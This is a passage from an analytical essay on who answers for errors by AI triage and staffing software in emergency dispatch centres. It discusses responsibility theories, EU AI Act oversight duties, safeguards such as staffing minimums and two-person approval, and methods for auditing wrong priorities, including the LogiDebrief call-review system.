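The people who approve a system also need a different kind of prediction than its users do. Anyone who knew the Copenhagen model's sensitivity could have predicted roughly how many cardiac arrests it would miss, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a good average doesn't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. He is right about any single call, but a manager who approves the model is accepting its average performance and can fairly be held accountable for that decision.

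Matthias partly concedes the point in his footnotes. He writes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, and that society decides to use a risky technology when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. On this view there is no responsibility gap, because the people who buy, configure and approve a system remain answerable even when its individual errors surprise them.

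### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) examines a military version of this reply. Roorda had argued that existing NATO targeting procedures prevent a gap, because commanders who follow them will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and commanders who don't follow them are clearly to blame.

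Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control a system from a distance, but they doubt that a procedure guarantees understanding. Programmers may know a weapon's limits and assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Then nobody both understands the system and expects to answer for it, which the two philosophers regard as a real gap in responsibility.

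A dispatch centre could easily end up in the same position. The provider's engineers might know that their software makes errors with some accents and expect the centre to take precautions. The centre's managers might accept responsibility for triage but believe that the software works for everyone. Even so, the gap would usually be somebody's fault, because the provider could have warned the centre and the managers could have asked for results by accent before approving the purchase.

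Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, a term that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons:

- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It got good results from the wrong feature, as a triage model would if it had learned to treat a calm voice as a sign of a minor problem.
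- Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on doesn't meet this condition.

They also give users a duty to check that a system will let them do their job. A pilot who could have checked the cockpit systems before a flight, and didn't, may be to blame for an error she can't prevent in the air. If she wasn't at fault, the people who designed or maintained the systems can be responsible instead. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. A dispatcher can hardly inspect a statistical model before a shift. She can ask how to override it and what to do if it fails, although the centre should have told her already.

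Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control leaves open whose reasons should count. If a council cuts the night shift to save money, knowing that callers will wait longer, the roster follows the council's reasons exactly and is arguably under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under human control can serve bad goals. Their account is still useful for assigning blame, because the councillors' understanding and control make them answerable for the wait.

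### The problem of many hands

Even when several people are answerable, it may be hard to say how much each contributed. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He rejected two common answers, holding the person at the top responsible for everything and holding the whole group responsible. In his later article, he observed that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible.

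Defenders of collective responsibility can reply that the organisation is best able to compensate victims and make reforms, and that blaming it avoids singling out individuals unfairly. Thompson accepts that organisations should sometimes pay, but he objects to blaming only the organisation, because that treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did.

He recommends describing the failure more narrowly. If a forecaster, a planner, a finance director and a council all contributed to an understaffed shift, investigators can usually establish who approved eight call-takers when the target required ten, even though the question of who caused a death may have no good answer.

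This doesn't solve the whole problem because, as Thompson admits, the harm may be far greater than the sum of everyone's mistakes. Four people can each make a small misjudgement and together leave thousands of callers waiting. He therefore wants organisations to make named people responsible for finding and correcting such weaknesses in future.

### Just culture

Just culture is a policy, best known from aviation, under which staff can report honest errors without punishment but still face discipline for recklessness or deliberate harm. EU aviation law, for example, protects decisions that match a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence. The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which reviewers consider whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances.

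It is fair to discipline a call-taker who disconnects callers because she wants a break, but not one who accepts a plausible low priority from the software and later reports the mistake. It is harder to judge a call-taker who stopped reading the software's summaries because everyone on her shift had stopped. She made a bad choice, but the substitution test suggests that the centre has a problem with workload, training or design. Punishing her would mostly discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

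A bereaved family may object that this shields the institution. If an inquiry concludes that "the system" failed, the managers who designed it avoid punishment along with the call-taker. Thompson makes a similar complaint about the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown it apart. Its report said that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers couldn't tell which jobs needed to change. Similarly, Victoria's public record doesn't show who decided against asking for money early in the pandemic.

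The objection is a good one, but just culture allows an inquiry to name people. An inquiry can record who set a roster, what they knew and what else they could have done, and still conclude that nobody deserves punishment. It should also judge managers by the same standard as call-takers. A planner who relied on a forecast that looked sound has made an honest error, while an executive who has the money to act but does nothing as answering times worsen for months is much closer to recklessness.

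### Who answers for a short shift?

The people who choose, approve and review a capacity setting are mainly responsible for it, because they can change it and have time to find out what it will do. A call-taker may have only seconds to question a call's priority, but a planner has days or weeks to question a roster and can use the Erlang C formula to estimate how removing two call-takers would affect waiting times.

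The planner is responsible for using sound data and a sensible method. If she asks for ten call-takers and the finance director pays for eight, the director is responsible for the shortage, provided the planner explained how it would affect callers. Whoever reviews a setting, such as an overflow threshold, is responsible for noticing when it no longer fits. If nobody was assigned to review it, whoever runs the centre is at fault.

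Dispatchers still have some duties when a shift is understaffed. They should report a growing queue to the duty manager, follow the overflow procedure and handle each call with as much care as time allows. They shouldn't disguise the problem, for instance by recording calls as answered when the callers are only on hold. A dispatcher who watches the queue grow for half an hour and tells nobody is to blame for staying silent, and for any harm that an earlier report would have prevented. An earlier report may have prevented very little harm if the duty manager had nobody to call in. The duty to report depends on being able to see the queue, which Victoria's call-takers couldn't always do.

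A report also removes the excuse of ignorance. After the first bad Friday, the planner can honestly say that the forecast had looked right. But once the duty manager has reported the same long queue three Fridays in a row, anyone who reads those reports and approves the same roster for the fourth knows it will lead to another long queue.

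## What must human oversight consist of?

Human oversight works only if somebody has the time, information and authority to correct a mistake before it harms a caller. A dispatcher can have all three when the software gives one caller the wrong priority, but a wrong capacity setting has to be corrected before the shift begins, by someone who has all three at that point. The European Union's detailed legal duties on human oversight won't apply to dispatch software until December 2027, and they probably won't cover a tool that only forecasts staffing.

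### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act permits the uses of AI it calls "high-risk" but attaches extra duties to them. Point 5(d) of the list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems used "to dispatch, or to establish priority in the dispatching of, emergency first response services", and systems that triage emergency patients.

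A tool stays on this list even if a human makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so a provider can't avoid the duties just by requiring a person to approve the output. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is an assistant that listens to a call, compares it with past calls and helps the call-taker notice a life-threatening emergency, which closely matches the Copenhagen cardiac arrest tool. Seattle's prompts would presumably also be high-risk if a European centre used them, because they classify callers as suitable for a nurse.

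A tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is outside point 5(d). But the Commission would assess linked tools as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about one person, so a transcription tool that feeds automated triage would probably be covered.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the duties as amended in July 2026. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, although awareness doesn't guarantee that they will resist it. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so one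 call-taker can lawfully be the only check on a triage recommendation.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the dispatch centre, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The centre must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think that normal use puts people at risk. It must also tell its staff about the system before using it.

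The centre must also inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The Act leaves open how to do this during an emergency call. A recorded notice before the call-taker answers could use up the five seconds Victoria's centre had to answer a call. A notice on the centre's website would not delay calls, but a regulator might not accept it.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment has to identify who could be harmed and how, describe the human oversight, and set out what the dispatch centre will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. The centre then sends the results to the national authority. Seattle put its prompts into live use without publishing anything comparable.

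Enforcement against public centres may be weak. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. This fine doesn't cover breaches of Article 27, so each country has to set its own penalty for skipping the required assessment. Each country also decides whether, and to what extent, public authorities can be fined.

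These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Only one of them, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the timeline *AI Act* (2025), which the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

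Many centres will have longer to comply. Systems already in use in December 2027 are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Triage software that counts as a medical device may come under a different part of the Act, which applies from August 2028.

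### Does the Act cover a staffing forecast?

Probably not, if the tool only predicts how many calls will arrive and how many call-takers the centre needs. Such a tool does not evaluate calls, send vehicles or decide who gets one first.

The Commission's draft supports this reading. It brings forecasting tools under point 5(d) only if they are specifically intended to decide when or where to dispatch emergency services. Its examples, mostly about fires and floods, show where it would draw the line:

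- A model of how a wildfire might spread is outside point 5(d), because it has no link to dispatching.
- A system that interprets weather data so that firefighters can be in position early is inside, but exempt from the duties. It only prepares a decision that analysts and a commander then confirm.
- A system that predicts a fire's course and clearly recommends where to send staff to contain it is high-risk, even though people make the decision.

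None of these is a staffing tool for a dispatch centre, so the positions in this table are inferences.

| AI tool | Likely position under point 5(d) |
|---|---|
| Forecasts calls and the number of call-takers needed | Outside |
| Decides when calls overflow to another centre | Probably outside |
| Suggests where free ambulances should wait | High-risk, or exempt as preparation, depending on how directly crews follow it |
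| Sets how many ambulances to hold back for critical calls | Probably high-risk, because it decides which callers can have the last ones |

The overflow entry is based on the Commission's example about phone networks, which puts AI that carries emergency call traffic outside point 5(d) "even if it may affect the availability of services". On that view, an AI version of the routing software that failed in the 2014 US outage would not be subject to these oversight duties.

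A rostering tool could still be high-risk because of its effect on staff. Point 4(b) of the same list covers AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of people's work. The Commission counts refusing leave or significantly changing regular hours among these decisions. Point 4(b) also covers tools that allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour, such as their speed or reliability, but not tools that use only availability and qualifications. The Act may therefore require human oversight of software that decides which call-takers have to start working weekends, but not of software that decides only how many call-takers there are.

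Older software mostly falls outside the Act. Lawmakers meant its definition of AI to exclude programs that only follow rules written by people, as most question protocols do. The definition probably also excludes a planner's spreadsheet, or a forecast that averages figures from the same hour in previous weeks.

There is a reasonable case for leaving staffing forecasts out. Article 14 suits a system that produces one output at a time for somebody to accept or reject, and a stop button cannot change a roster published three weeks earlier. But then no one has a duty under Article 26 to check the forecast, and events in Victoria showed how much harm a staffing shortage can do. The Commission's guidance could also change. Its consultation closed in July 2026, and *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to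 adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Rules in England and the United States

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the provider and DCB0160 for the deployer. The versions published in 2018 require each organisation to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standards apply whether or not the software is AI, so they can cover a fixed-rule triage protocol that the EU Act probably wouldn't.

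The two standards were probably not meant for a staffing forecast, which is further from patient care, but their method would suit one well. Like chest pain coded as heartburn, a call left unanswered for three minutes is a hazard with causes, a severity and a person who can reduce it.

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who run them and provide human oversight. The memorandum doesn't bind most 911 centres because they are local bodies, but a city could copy its requirements into a contract.

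US professional bodies address capacity through the National Emergency Number Association's target for answering calls and APCO's staffing worksheet. Because the answering target measures results, it applies whatever software produced a bad forecast, but a centre misses it only after callers have waited.

The *AI special project final report* from EENA, the European Emergency Number Association, describes a 2024 project that tested AI tools for translation and transcription, triage, and noise cancellation, and produced recommendations for centres and providers. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* presents the Act as a framework for keeping control of AI instead of a set of rigid rules. That description fits Article 26, which leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A centre could therefore add AI oversight to a call-taker's job without giving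 her more time to do it.

### During a call

Giving call-takers time to question a recommendation means slower answering or more staff. In the staffing example, ten call-takers handle 120 three-minute calls an hour and answer 93% within 15 seconds. If they spend 20 seconds checking the software on every call, the share falls to 86%. Getting back to 93% takes an eleventh call-taker, and staffing that post around the clock takes about seven employees.

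Checking one call in ten would delay answering much less than checking every call, since the centre would still answer 92% of calls within 15 seconds. So managers should choose which recommendations staff check rather than telling them to check everything. Recommendations to divert a caller or lower a priority are the obvious ones to check, because a mistake there leaves a sick person waiting.

The dispatcher also needs information that can expose a mistake. If the screen shows that the software transcribed "he can't breathe" as "a cold", she can see what went wrong. A label such as "low priority, 87% confidence" gives her nothing to compare with the call. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers to state a system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A centre could use those figures to warn call-takers that the tool performs poorly with, for example,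 a regional accent.

A call-taker should be able to override the software's priority in one action, and managers shouldn't count the override against her. If the software requires a typed reason before it accepts a higher priority, a call-taker with a full queue has an incentive to leave the low one in place. The centre can ask for the reason after the call.

When overriding is easy, dispatchers also make some bad overrides. In the Swedish trial, overrides made the choice of patient slightly worse on average. Dispatchers therefore need to learn how their overrides turned out, and a centre can reasonably make it easier to raise a priority than to lower one.

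Ramos suggests a different division of work, in which AI manages routine calls and dispatchers become supervisors who step in when a call is complex or high-risk. This would save a lot of labour, but a supervisor watching five three-minute calls at once can give each 36 seconds of attention. When she has to decide whether to step in, she will have heard only fragments of the conversation.

### During a shift

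The duty manager must be able to call in staff, release ambulances from the reserve and switch the software off at any hour, without first getting an executive's approval.

Calling people in requires someone to be on standby. Suppose two call-takers are on standby for the busiest four hours of every evening, at a quarter of normal pay. That costs as much as 730 paid hours a year, about a third of one full-time contract, plus full pay whenever they come in. Rostering both for those hours would cost 2,920 hours. But someone who lives 45 minutes away would arrive too late to help when a motorway crash floods the lines for 20 minutes. Standby also fails when the whole workforce is exhausted, as Victoria's was by late 2021.

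Releasing an ambulance from the reserve shifts risk from less urgent patients to critical ones. In the invented fleet of ten, cutting the reserve from three ambulances to two shortens the wait for less urgent patients but more than doubles the share of critical calls for which no ambulance is free. The medical director should decide in advance how far the duty manager can reduce the reserve, since nobody can weigh that trade-off properly during a difficult night shift.

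Switching the software off is harder if the centre has already cut staff because of the time it saves. Suppose a note-taking tool cut the average call from 3.6 minutes to 3, and the centre then reduced the shift from twelve call-takers to ten. With the tool off, those ten would answer only 79% of calls within 15 seconds. Eleven would answer 89%, and getting above 90% would take all twelve. A duty manager who distrusts the tool has to choose between its errors and a longer queue, so the stop button that Article 14 requires may go unused. The centre can avoid this by keeping some of the call-takers the tool was supposed to replace, but that reduces the saving that justified buying it.

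### Between shifts

Every capacity setting needs a named owner who approves it, dates it and reviews it. The simplest tool for this is a register that records what each value was based on, so that someone can tell when it no longer fits. An invented extract might look like this:

| Setting | Value | Based on | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening call-takers | 10 | 120 calls an hour, 3 minutes each | Head of planning | Monthly, or after two evenings with calls 10% above forecast |
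| Overflow to neighbouring centre | 10 callers waiting | 10 call-takers on duty | Head of operations | Every six months, or when any shift falls below 8 |
| Ambulances in reserve | 2 | 2 critical calls an hour | Medical director | Every six months, or when triage rules change |

The most important column shows what each value was based on. A threshold of ten waiting callers looks fine by itself but suspicious next to a night shift of five.

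The owner must also be able to pay for a correction, or at least have a duty to warn whoever can. Victoria's dispatch centre knew that it needed more call-takers long before it had the money to hire them. Reviews must also come early enough for the owner to act. If a recruit takes a year to qualify, as in Los Angeles, a quarterly review of next quarter's staffing comes too late to prevent a shortage by hiring.

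Keeping a register takes a few hours of meetings a month. Managers may also dislike it because it records who accepted a long wait for callers, and when. But it can protect them in court by showing that they weighed the risks.

### Software that may raise a priority but not lower it

Under this rule, the call-taker sets a priority first, and the software can then only increase it. The order matters because a low suggestion from the software, if shown first, can influence her before she has formed a view.

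The drawback of extra caution is over-triage, which mostly harms other critical patients. The invented fleet receives two critical and four less urgent calls an hour and keeps two ambulances in reserve. Suppose the software raises one of those four less urgent calls to critical every hour. The share of critical calls for which no ambulance is free then rises from 1.4% to 3.0%, while the remaining less urgent patients still wait about 11 minutes.

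The rule can still be worthwhile. On these figures, it reduces critical patients' total waiting time if at least about one in 30 upgrades is a genuine emergency. That is a low threshold, but it would be higher for a fleet with less spare capacity.

The rule would ban Seattle's prompts, which only suggest responses short of sending an ambulance immediately. A fire chief who is short of ambulances could object that over-triage is already common and that software should help correct it. The objection has some force, because human call-takers could still lower a priority under this rule, but software could not help them find the calls where that is safe.

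### A second review before diversion

A centre that wants software to suggest diversions could have a second person check each one. If one diverted caller in 200 were seriously ill, and a two-minute review caught half of these cases, the centre would use about 13 hours of staff time for each seriously ill caller it kept from being diverted, which seems worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's independence. If she sees the same screen and recommendation as her colleague and catches only one case in ten, the figure rises to 67 hours. She should therefore hear part of the call, or at least read the caller's words, before she sees what the software recommended and what her colleague decided.

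The centre also needs a rule for when no reviewer is free. Sending an ambulance is safer for the caller, but it would suspend diversion on the busiest evenings, when ambulances are also likely to be scarce.

### A minimum that no forecast can reduce

Suppose a centre gets 40 three-minute calls an hour at night and needs five call-takers, who answer 95% of calls within 15 seconds. One week the forecast wrongly predicts 30 calls an hour, so the software rosters four. If one of them is ill, the remaining three answer 59% within 15 seconds, and the average wait is 80 seconds. With a fixed minimum of five, the same absence would leave four, who would answer 85% within 15 seconds, with an average wait of 16 seconds.

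Adding one person for six hours every night requires nearly two employees, based on San Francisco's figure for the hours each employee is available. On a night when the forecast of 30 calls is right, five call-takers would be busy only 30% of the time, and a finance director will notice the idle time. The staffing minimum is insurance against a wrong forecast, so its benefit appears on only a handful of nights, even though its cost is easy to see.

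Setting a staffing minimum doesn't guarantee that there will be enough staff to meet it, as Washington, DC's staffing gap showed. Budget-holders can also come to treat the minimum as the normal level, so that the fewest staff who can safely cover the quietest night become the standard shift.

### Two people to approve a threshold change

A small change to an alert threshold can affect every caller for years, so it makes sense for two people to approve it. This takes perhaps an hour of someone's time per change. The delay is a bigger problem, because a duty manager whose lines are overloaded at 3 a.m. can't wait for a second person's approval. She could be allowed to make temporary changes alone, such as sending overflow calls to a neighbouring centre sooner, provided they expire at the end of her shift.

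Requiring two signatures can also make each signer less careful, if both assume the other has checked the calculation. Giving them different jobs helps. The planner might confirm that the calculation is right, while the medical director confirms that the effect on patients is acceptable.

This arrangement doesn't cover settings that nobody changes, such as Intrado's default alarm ranking or a forgotten overflow threshold, so those settings need review dates.

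### Practised fallback

London's ambulance staff could return to pen and paper in November 1992 because they had worked without the new system until the end of October. After five years of automated dispatch, many of them probably couldn't have. The AI Act lets providers use backup plans to make a high-risk system more robust, but the centre's staff must carry out those plans, and they lose the skill to do so without practice.

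Drills take little extra staff time. In the note-taking example, the centre needs two extra call-takers to work safely without the tool. If each of four crews practises for two hours every quarter, the drills add 64 staff hours a year. The first drills should use simulated calls, since an unpractised crew could make mistakes with real ones.

A drill should also include an unannounced failure, like the server overload in Copenhagen. The fallback must be independent of whatever has failed, which it was not in Washington state in 2014.

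### Green's objection

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them.

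Second, he argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Officials adopt a tool because a person will check it, even though they would otherwise have rejected it. When the tool fails, they can blame that person instead of the agency that bought it or the company that built it. This creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In Seattle, a councillor was reassured by the humans "in the loop", although the city then had no published evidence that they caught the software's mistakes.

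Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. On the trial evidence, Copenhagen's alerts would fail the first stage, because dispatchers recognised about as many cardiac arrests without them, while Sweden's risk score might narrowly pass.

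One reply is that people in a dispatch room do more than correct software. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as keeping a system going when part of it fails and treating the people it affects with dignity. A call-taker who never catches a wrong priority still explains how to do chest compressions. Green could accept this and answer that a centre should then defend the call-taker's job on those grounds and stop presenting her as protection against wrong priorities.

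Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Providers have separate duties on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain after providers meet those duties. The Commission's view that human involvement can't change a system's classification prevents the most direct version of the move Green describes. But the draft guidelines still allow some of it. They exempt the weather tool for positioning firefighters partly because analysts and a commander will confirm its output, without requiring evidence that they would notice bad output.

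A third reply is that a small dispatch centre can't run a randomised trial before buying software, and unaided call-takers make plenty of mistakes too. If the standard of proof is too high, callers lose tools that would have helped them. But the centre could still get evidence by using trials from elsewhere, or by running the tool silently on its own calls for a few months and comparing the results with its staff's decisions.

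Johann Laux accepts much of Green's worry about overseers but wants to design institutions that account for it. His 2023 paper *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* proposes principles that include fixed-term mandates, which resemble dated settings, and collective decisions, which resemble two-person approval.

Green's objection probably holds for a policy that depends on a busy dispatcher noticing errors. It applies much less to a staffing minimum, which protects callers even if nobody notices the forecast is wrong. His demand for evidence also suits capacity tools better than a stop button does, and meeting it would take only past data. Before letting forecasting software set its rosters, a centre would have to show that the forecasts beat a plain average of recent days. In the Quebec tests, a large AI model failed to beat that average.

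## How can wrong triage and capacity recommendations be detected and corrected?

To find wrong triage recommendations, a dispatch centre has to learn what happened to callers afterwards, including a random sample of those the software rated as low priority. This usually takes longer than finding capacity errors, because much of the evidence is in hospital and death records that the centre doesn't hold. The centre can detect a wrong capacity setting within hours by comparing the forecast with the actual calls, staff and waiting times during the shift, although a correctly staffed shift also has bad hours by chance.

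### Why low-priority calls need checking

A centre that reviews only the calls its software flagged as urgent will find over-triage but miss under-triage, because the software rated the under-triaged calls as less urgent. Complaints reveal some under-triaged calls, but they can miss cases in which the patient died alone.

*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 people who contacted England's NHS 111 line, where call-takers use rule-based software. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them had died or needed organ support. NHS 111 had advised 310 of these people to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment. A review limited to calls triaged as urgent would have missed all 310, about a quarter of the serious outcomes. Some of the 310 may have been only mildly ill when they called, so these may not all have been triage errors.

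Callers who get no ambulance can still be at risk even when a dispatch centre's sensitivity is high. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* examined suspected COVID-19 calls to an ambulance service. Dispatchers sent an ambulance to 95% of the patients who later died or needed organ support, whereas NHS 111 rated 74% of such patients as urgent. Yet 3.5% of the patients who got no ambulance died or needed organ support, compared with 1.3% of the low-urgency NHS 111 callers. The ambulance service's callers were sicker to begin with. A centre should therefore report both its sensitivity and the risk among callers who get no ambulance.

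### Linking a call to what happened next

No single record shows whether a priority was right, so a centre needs several.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance crew's findings | The patient's condition soon after the call | Doesn't exist if no ambulance went |
| Hospital admission | Serious illness that the triage missed | The admission may be planned or unrelated |
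| Death register | The worst outcomes | Some patients would have died anyway |
| Repeat calls | A possible problem, within hours | Misses people who drove to hospital or gave up |

*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* matched nearly 99,000 English calls to hospital records using patients' NHS numbers and dates of birth. Patients whom clinicians rated as low urgency but hospitals admitted within 24 hours accounted for 1.5% of all calls and 18.6% of the patients admitted. A service could accurately report either figure, but the smaller one sounds far more reassuring. The 18.6% probably overstates the errors, because 63% of these patients went home within a day and a few had planned admissions.

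Matching records is easiest in countries where everyone has a personal number. *Treat and release* used Danish personal numbers to trace hospital visits and deaths among patients whom ambulance crews had left at home. The United States has no national patient number, so a centre there usually needs agreements with local hospitals and has to match names and dates of birth.

A centre can also start with seriously ill patients and check what priority its dispatchers gave them. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* examined the priority that Oslo's dispatchers had given 3,633 patients in the national trauma registry. Dispatchers had given a high priority to 85% of the severely injured and under-triaged the other 15%. This method finds missed cases efficiently but measures over-triage poorly, because most people with minor injuries never enter a trauma registry.

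The centre also has to decide how long to follow each caller. *Supporting the ambulance service to safely convey fewer patients to hospital*, a study protocol about suspected seizures, uses three days for its main analysis and 30 days for a secondary one. It cites evidence that when a crew leaves a patient at home, about 75% of subsequent deaths and repeat contacts happen within three days. A longer period captures more of these events but also more unrelated illness.

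Repeat contacts need a similar definition. In *An analysis of ambulance re-contacts after non-conveyance*, de Loor, Verheij and colleagues (2025) found that 4.2% of Dutch patients not taken to hospital by ambulance crews had contact with the ambulance service again within 72 hours. In *Patient safety and predictors for subsequent healthcare contact after self-care referral*, about 30% of Swedish adults advised by a crew to look after themselves sought more care. The Swedish figure includes visits to local clinics, so it doesn't show that Swedish crews made worse decisions. De Loor and colleagues warn that a re-contact rate has limited value without the reasons, which they sorted into those related to the illness, the patient, the professional, or none of these.

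### How many calls to review

If a share $p$ of diversions is wrong, the chance that $n$ random reviews find none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that figure has to be 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When 2% of diversions are wrong, this takes 149 reviews. When 0.5% are wrong, it takes 598.

These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong diversion. If she catches only half of them, the number of reviews needed rises from 149 to 299. She needs the outcome records as well as the recording, because a recording can sound reasonable even when the patient was having a heart attack.

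If 149 reviews find no wrong diversions, the error rate is probably below 2%, but at a centre that diverts 20,000 callers a year, a rate of 1.9% would still mean 380 people wrongly diverted. Finding a few errors doesn't measure the rate precisely either, because three wrong diversions in 149 reviews are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

The centre should also review every diverted caller who calls back, is admitted to hospital or dies within three days. Reviewers will find more errors per hour in these cases than in randomly selected ones, but the centre can only estimate how common errors are from the random sample. Random reviews may also uncover a kind of mistake that nobody thought to look for.

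### Silent running

In silent running, the software scores real calls but nobody in the dispatch room sees the scores, and the centre later compares them with what happened. The Copenhagen and Swedish trials both included a version of this, because the software also scored the calls in the comparison groups.

Silent running is particularly useful before a centre starts diverting callers. Suppose the software silently marks 1,000 callers as suitable for a nurse line, but dispatchers send ambulances to 700 of them. If crews find that 14 of those 700 are seriously ill, 2% of these diversions would have been wrong, and the centre learns this without harming anyone. Once the prompts go live, dispatchers will divert many such callers without a crew examining them, so the centre loses its best evidence. It can keep some by still hiding the prompts on a small random share of calls.

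An NHS radiology service tested chest X-ray software this way, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. The service used the results to prepare the safety case that England's DCB0160 standard requires. A dispatch centre could do the same.

Silent running can't show how people will respond to the software. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that a silent run can test accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases but can't directly show whether the software reduces staff workload. In Copenhagen, a silent run at full volume could have exposed the overloaded server, but it couldn't have shown that dispatchers would ignore some correct alerts.

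There is also no formal guidance on silent evaluation of healthcare AI, according to a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. A provider's "successful silent trial" could therefore have lasted a fortnight or a year. A centre should ask how many calls the trial covered and whether anyone checked the patients' outcomes.

### Automated review of 911 calls in Nashville

*LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to check recorded 911 calls against the protocols of Nashville's dispatch centre. Staff there manually reviewed 3.32% of calls, and each review took an average of 11.5 minutes.

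Giving a language model the whole transcript and all the rules at once worked badly. As the material grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a small model's success rate fell from 78% to 42%. So the researchers split the protocols into 2,215 requirements and wrote each as a logical rule with conditions. For example, a call-taker should tell the caller not to raise a bitten limb if the animal was a snake, but to raise it after other bites. The language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the caller mentioned a snake, and the rules combine the answers into a review form, so a supervisor can trace a wrong result to a particular question.

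Chen and colleagues compared the system with human reviewers on 1,244 real calls. They report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number.

| System, tested on real calls | Individual checks | Whole form correct |
|---|---|---|
| LogiDebrief with GPT-4o | 94–96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o with the manuals and worked examples | 88% | 59% |
| LogiDebrief with Llama 3.2, a small model | 81–89% | 59% |

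The 94% for whole forms is surprisingly high. A form counts as correct only if every check on it is correct, and ten independent checks at 95% each would all be right only about 60% of the time. For 94% to hold, nearly all the mistakes would have to fall in the same few calls. The results in the table also depend heavily on the underlying model, so a centre should repeat its tests whenever the provider changes the model.

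Chen and colleagues also overstate how much the system increased coverage. They say it raised the number of calls reviewed by between 74% and 85%, based on the 1,701 calls it processed. But humans had also reviewed 1,244 of those calls, so only 457 were additional, an increase of between 20% and 23%.

LogiDebrief's main limit is that it checks whether the call-taker followed protocol, not what happened to the patient. A call-taker can ask every question, get a misleading answer, assign a dangerously low priority and still receive a perfect evaluation. The system sends a check to a human when the model's stated confidence is below 70%, so errors made with higher confidence aren't sent. LogiDebrief sometimes caught mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked.

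Two of the researchers later studied a related training system that used simulated callers instead of live calls. In *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, Chen and Ma (2026) found that 28% of the errors trainees blamed on the system were the trainees' own. One trainee had asked for an address but hadn't verified it, and thought the system was wrong to mark him down. Dispatchers under stress might misjudge a triage tool in the same way, so a centre should check their error reports against recordings. It shouldn't dismiss the reports, though, because the study didn't attribute the other 72% to trainees' mistakes. Both studies come from a single city.

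### Accuracy that declines, or differs between groups

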